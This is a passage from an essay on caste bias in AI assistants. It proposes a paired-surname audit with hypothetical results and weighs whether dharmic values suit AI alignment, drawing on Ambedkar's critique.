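A designer can test for this problem directly. Suppose a team writes 400 requests for career advice from school-leavers with different marks, interests and home towns. It sends each request to the assistant twice, once signed with the surname Sharma and once with Kamble, a surname many Dalits in Maharashtra have. Readers who cannot see the surname then record whether each reply recommends a professional degree, such as engineering or law.

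| | Kamble is told to consider a degree | Kamble is not |
|---|---|---|
| **Sharma is told to consider a degree** | 292 | 44 |
| **Sharma is not** | 16 | 48 |

Sharma gets the recommendation 336 times (84%) and Kamble 308 times (77%). The 340 pairs with matching advice are not evidence of bias either way, so the team should look at the 60 that differ. Of these, 44 favor Sharma and 16 favor Kamble. If the surname did not matter, they would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

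Models also change their answers for trivial reasons, so for comparison the team sends the same requests signed Sharma and Joshi, both common Brahmin surnames. The answers differ in 40 pairs, 21 one way and 19 the other. Ordinary inconsistency may therefore account for much of the disagreement between Sharma and Kamble, but it does not explain the lean towards Sharma.

Suppose the 60 pairs had split 30 to 30. Both surnames would get the recommendation equally often, so comparing averages would reveal no problem. Yet 30 people called Kamble would have missed a suggestion they would have received as Sharma. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) documents this kind of harm in hiring tests with American names, where swapping a name changed individual scores without favouring one group. The team should therefore count how many pairs differ as well as which surname they favour.

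A surname can also signal region or religion, so a real test would need many surnames from several states. It should use both English and Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians type. The team should not rely on the assistant's stated reasons, because Roy and colleagues found that models' explanations often don't match their decisions.

The team also needs a rule for when a difference is acceptable. A reasonable rule would let caste add true and useful information to an answer, but never remove an option or weaken a recommendation. It would also forbid the assistant from guessing the caste of someone who has not mentioned it. If a student writes that he belongs to a Scheduled Caste, the assistant should tell him about reserved college places. If he only signs his name Kamble, it can mention reserved places to both him and Sharma. Neither version of the requests mentions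 caste, so the seven-point gap breaks the rule.

Reserved places are themselves benefits that depend on birth, so the question about birth needs an exception. A reserved place makes up for a disadvantage that other people imposed because of birth, and a legislature can end the reservation when the disadvantage has gone. Manu's graded rules, by contrast, created the disadvantage and were meant to be permanent.

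This test would find faults that Madan's scores for scope, harm and helpfulness cannot. A reply that suggests a course in hospital housekeeping is harmless, relevant and polite, and could score well on all three. The fault is visible only when that reply is compared with the one Sharma got. A team that adds dharmic values to a model should run the test before and after the training. If the gap stays at seven points, training the model in ahimsa has not reduced it.

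### Three replies on behalf of dharma

The defender Varshney quotes warns against "throwing the baby out with the bath water". Ambedkar's own work partly supports this reply, since he saw democratic potential in the unity of all selves and kept the word *dhamma*. A story about Narayana Guru, who used Vedanta against caste, might teach a model, or a person, more than an abstract ban on discrimination. A designer who refuses everything Hindu would lose such material and have trouble explaining himself to several hundred million Hindus who reject untouchability.

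But a story contains more than the lesson someone wants from it. Varshney left Ekalavya's birth out of his retelling. Training a model on the epic itself would expose the model to that detail, and nobody has shown which part of the story it would learn.

Another reply is that dharma is no worse than the traditions that Western companies draw on. Aristotle held in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature, and Leviticus lets the Israelites buy foreign slaves and leave them to their children. Yet philosophers still build on Aristotle's ethics, and few people think that a machine trained to be honest and brave in his sense would defend slavery.

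The comparison is fair, so everyone should answer the same questions, including a company that takes advice from churches or Aristotelians. Modern Aristotelians openly dropped Aristotle's defence of natural slavery, which was easy because nobody thinks the *Politics* is infallible. The Bible is a closer parallel, since slaveholders and abolitionists both quoted it as scripture. No court or employer now uses Aristotle to decide who is a slave, but many Indian households have admitted to practising untouchability, and some would give religion as the reason. A careless selection from the law books can therefore do more damage in India than one from Aristotle.

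The comparison also weakens Varshney's complaint that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is Western. Article 2 forbids distinctions based on birth, and the delegates at Mahad demanded equal status from birth twenty-one years before the United Nations adopted the Declaration. A Dalit who wants that article in a model's instructions is asking for a principle that Indians had already demanded themselves.

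The last reply is that some proposals borrow little more than a word. If Madan had called the dharma score "scope", the formula and the 70.9% would be the same, and hardly any of Ambedkar's criticism applies to it. But a proposal defended in this way cannot claim to draw on dharma's wisdom. The word may also make a rule seem more authoritative than it should. A company that tells patients its chatbot will not discuss a subject because of its *dharma* makes a business decision sound sacred, whereas Ambedkar wanted Hindus to call law "law" rather than religion.

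### Reject, select or rebuild

A designer who accepts these criticisms could refuse to use dharma at all and take the values from a constitution or a declaration of rights. This is the simplest course and settles the question about birth. But it changes only the values that designers add, and will not remove the caste associations a model has already learned. The audit found such associations in Grok, Gemini and Claude, even though developers did not train any of them to follow the Manusmriti.

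Designers could instead keep whatever in dharma passes an outside standard, such as equal treatment regardless of birth. This would keep ahimsa and truthfulness but drop hereditary duties, which is close to what Ambedkar advised Hindus to do in 1936. A defender may object that dharma then contributes nothing. The outside standard does decide what to keep, but stories and familiar words can still help people understand and apply a value. The designer has to say openly that equality was the test, and not claim that dharma always meant this.

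*AMBEDKAR* (2025) presents a method for reducing bias as a model generates text. It is an example of working from an outside standard, with the stated aim of "constitutional alignment", and it reports a flatter distribution across castes after the intervention. It also deals with caste directly, which the results of Vedula and colleagues suggest is necessary.

The most ambitious course is to rebuild the tradition in public, as Ambedkar rebuilt Buddhism. A team would publish the texts it used, the passages it dropped or changed, its reasons, the results of tests like the one with two surnames, and a procedure for revising all of these. It should avoid his habit of presenting changes as the founder's original meaning. With this candour, the rebuilt tradition would lose some authority among believers, who may not want a dharma edited by a committee, but later users could revise it without having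 to prove what Manu or Krishna really meant.

Rebuilding also makes it more important who takes part. Vaibhav Wankhede, a marketer who writes as a member of a marginalised caste, argues in ThePrint's *AI is learning caste bias in India* that Dalits need to be "in the rooms where tech is built" and that citizens should have a right to question a system's decisions. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate likewise wants Dalit scholars and organisations to help design the tests. Both proposals would help, but consent has to include the option of refusing. A Dalit adviser who can only suggest changes to a dharmic system has less power than the delegates claimed at Mahad. Some Dalits might help rebuild dharma for a machine, and others would refuse, as Ambedkar did when he left Hinduism. A team that asks them should be prepared to use another source of values if they say no.
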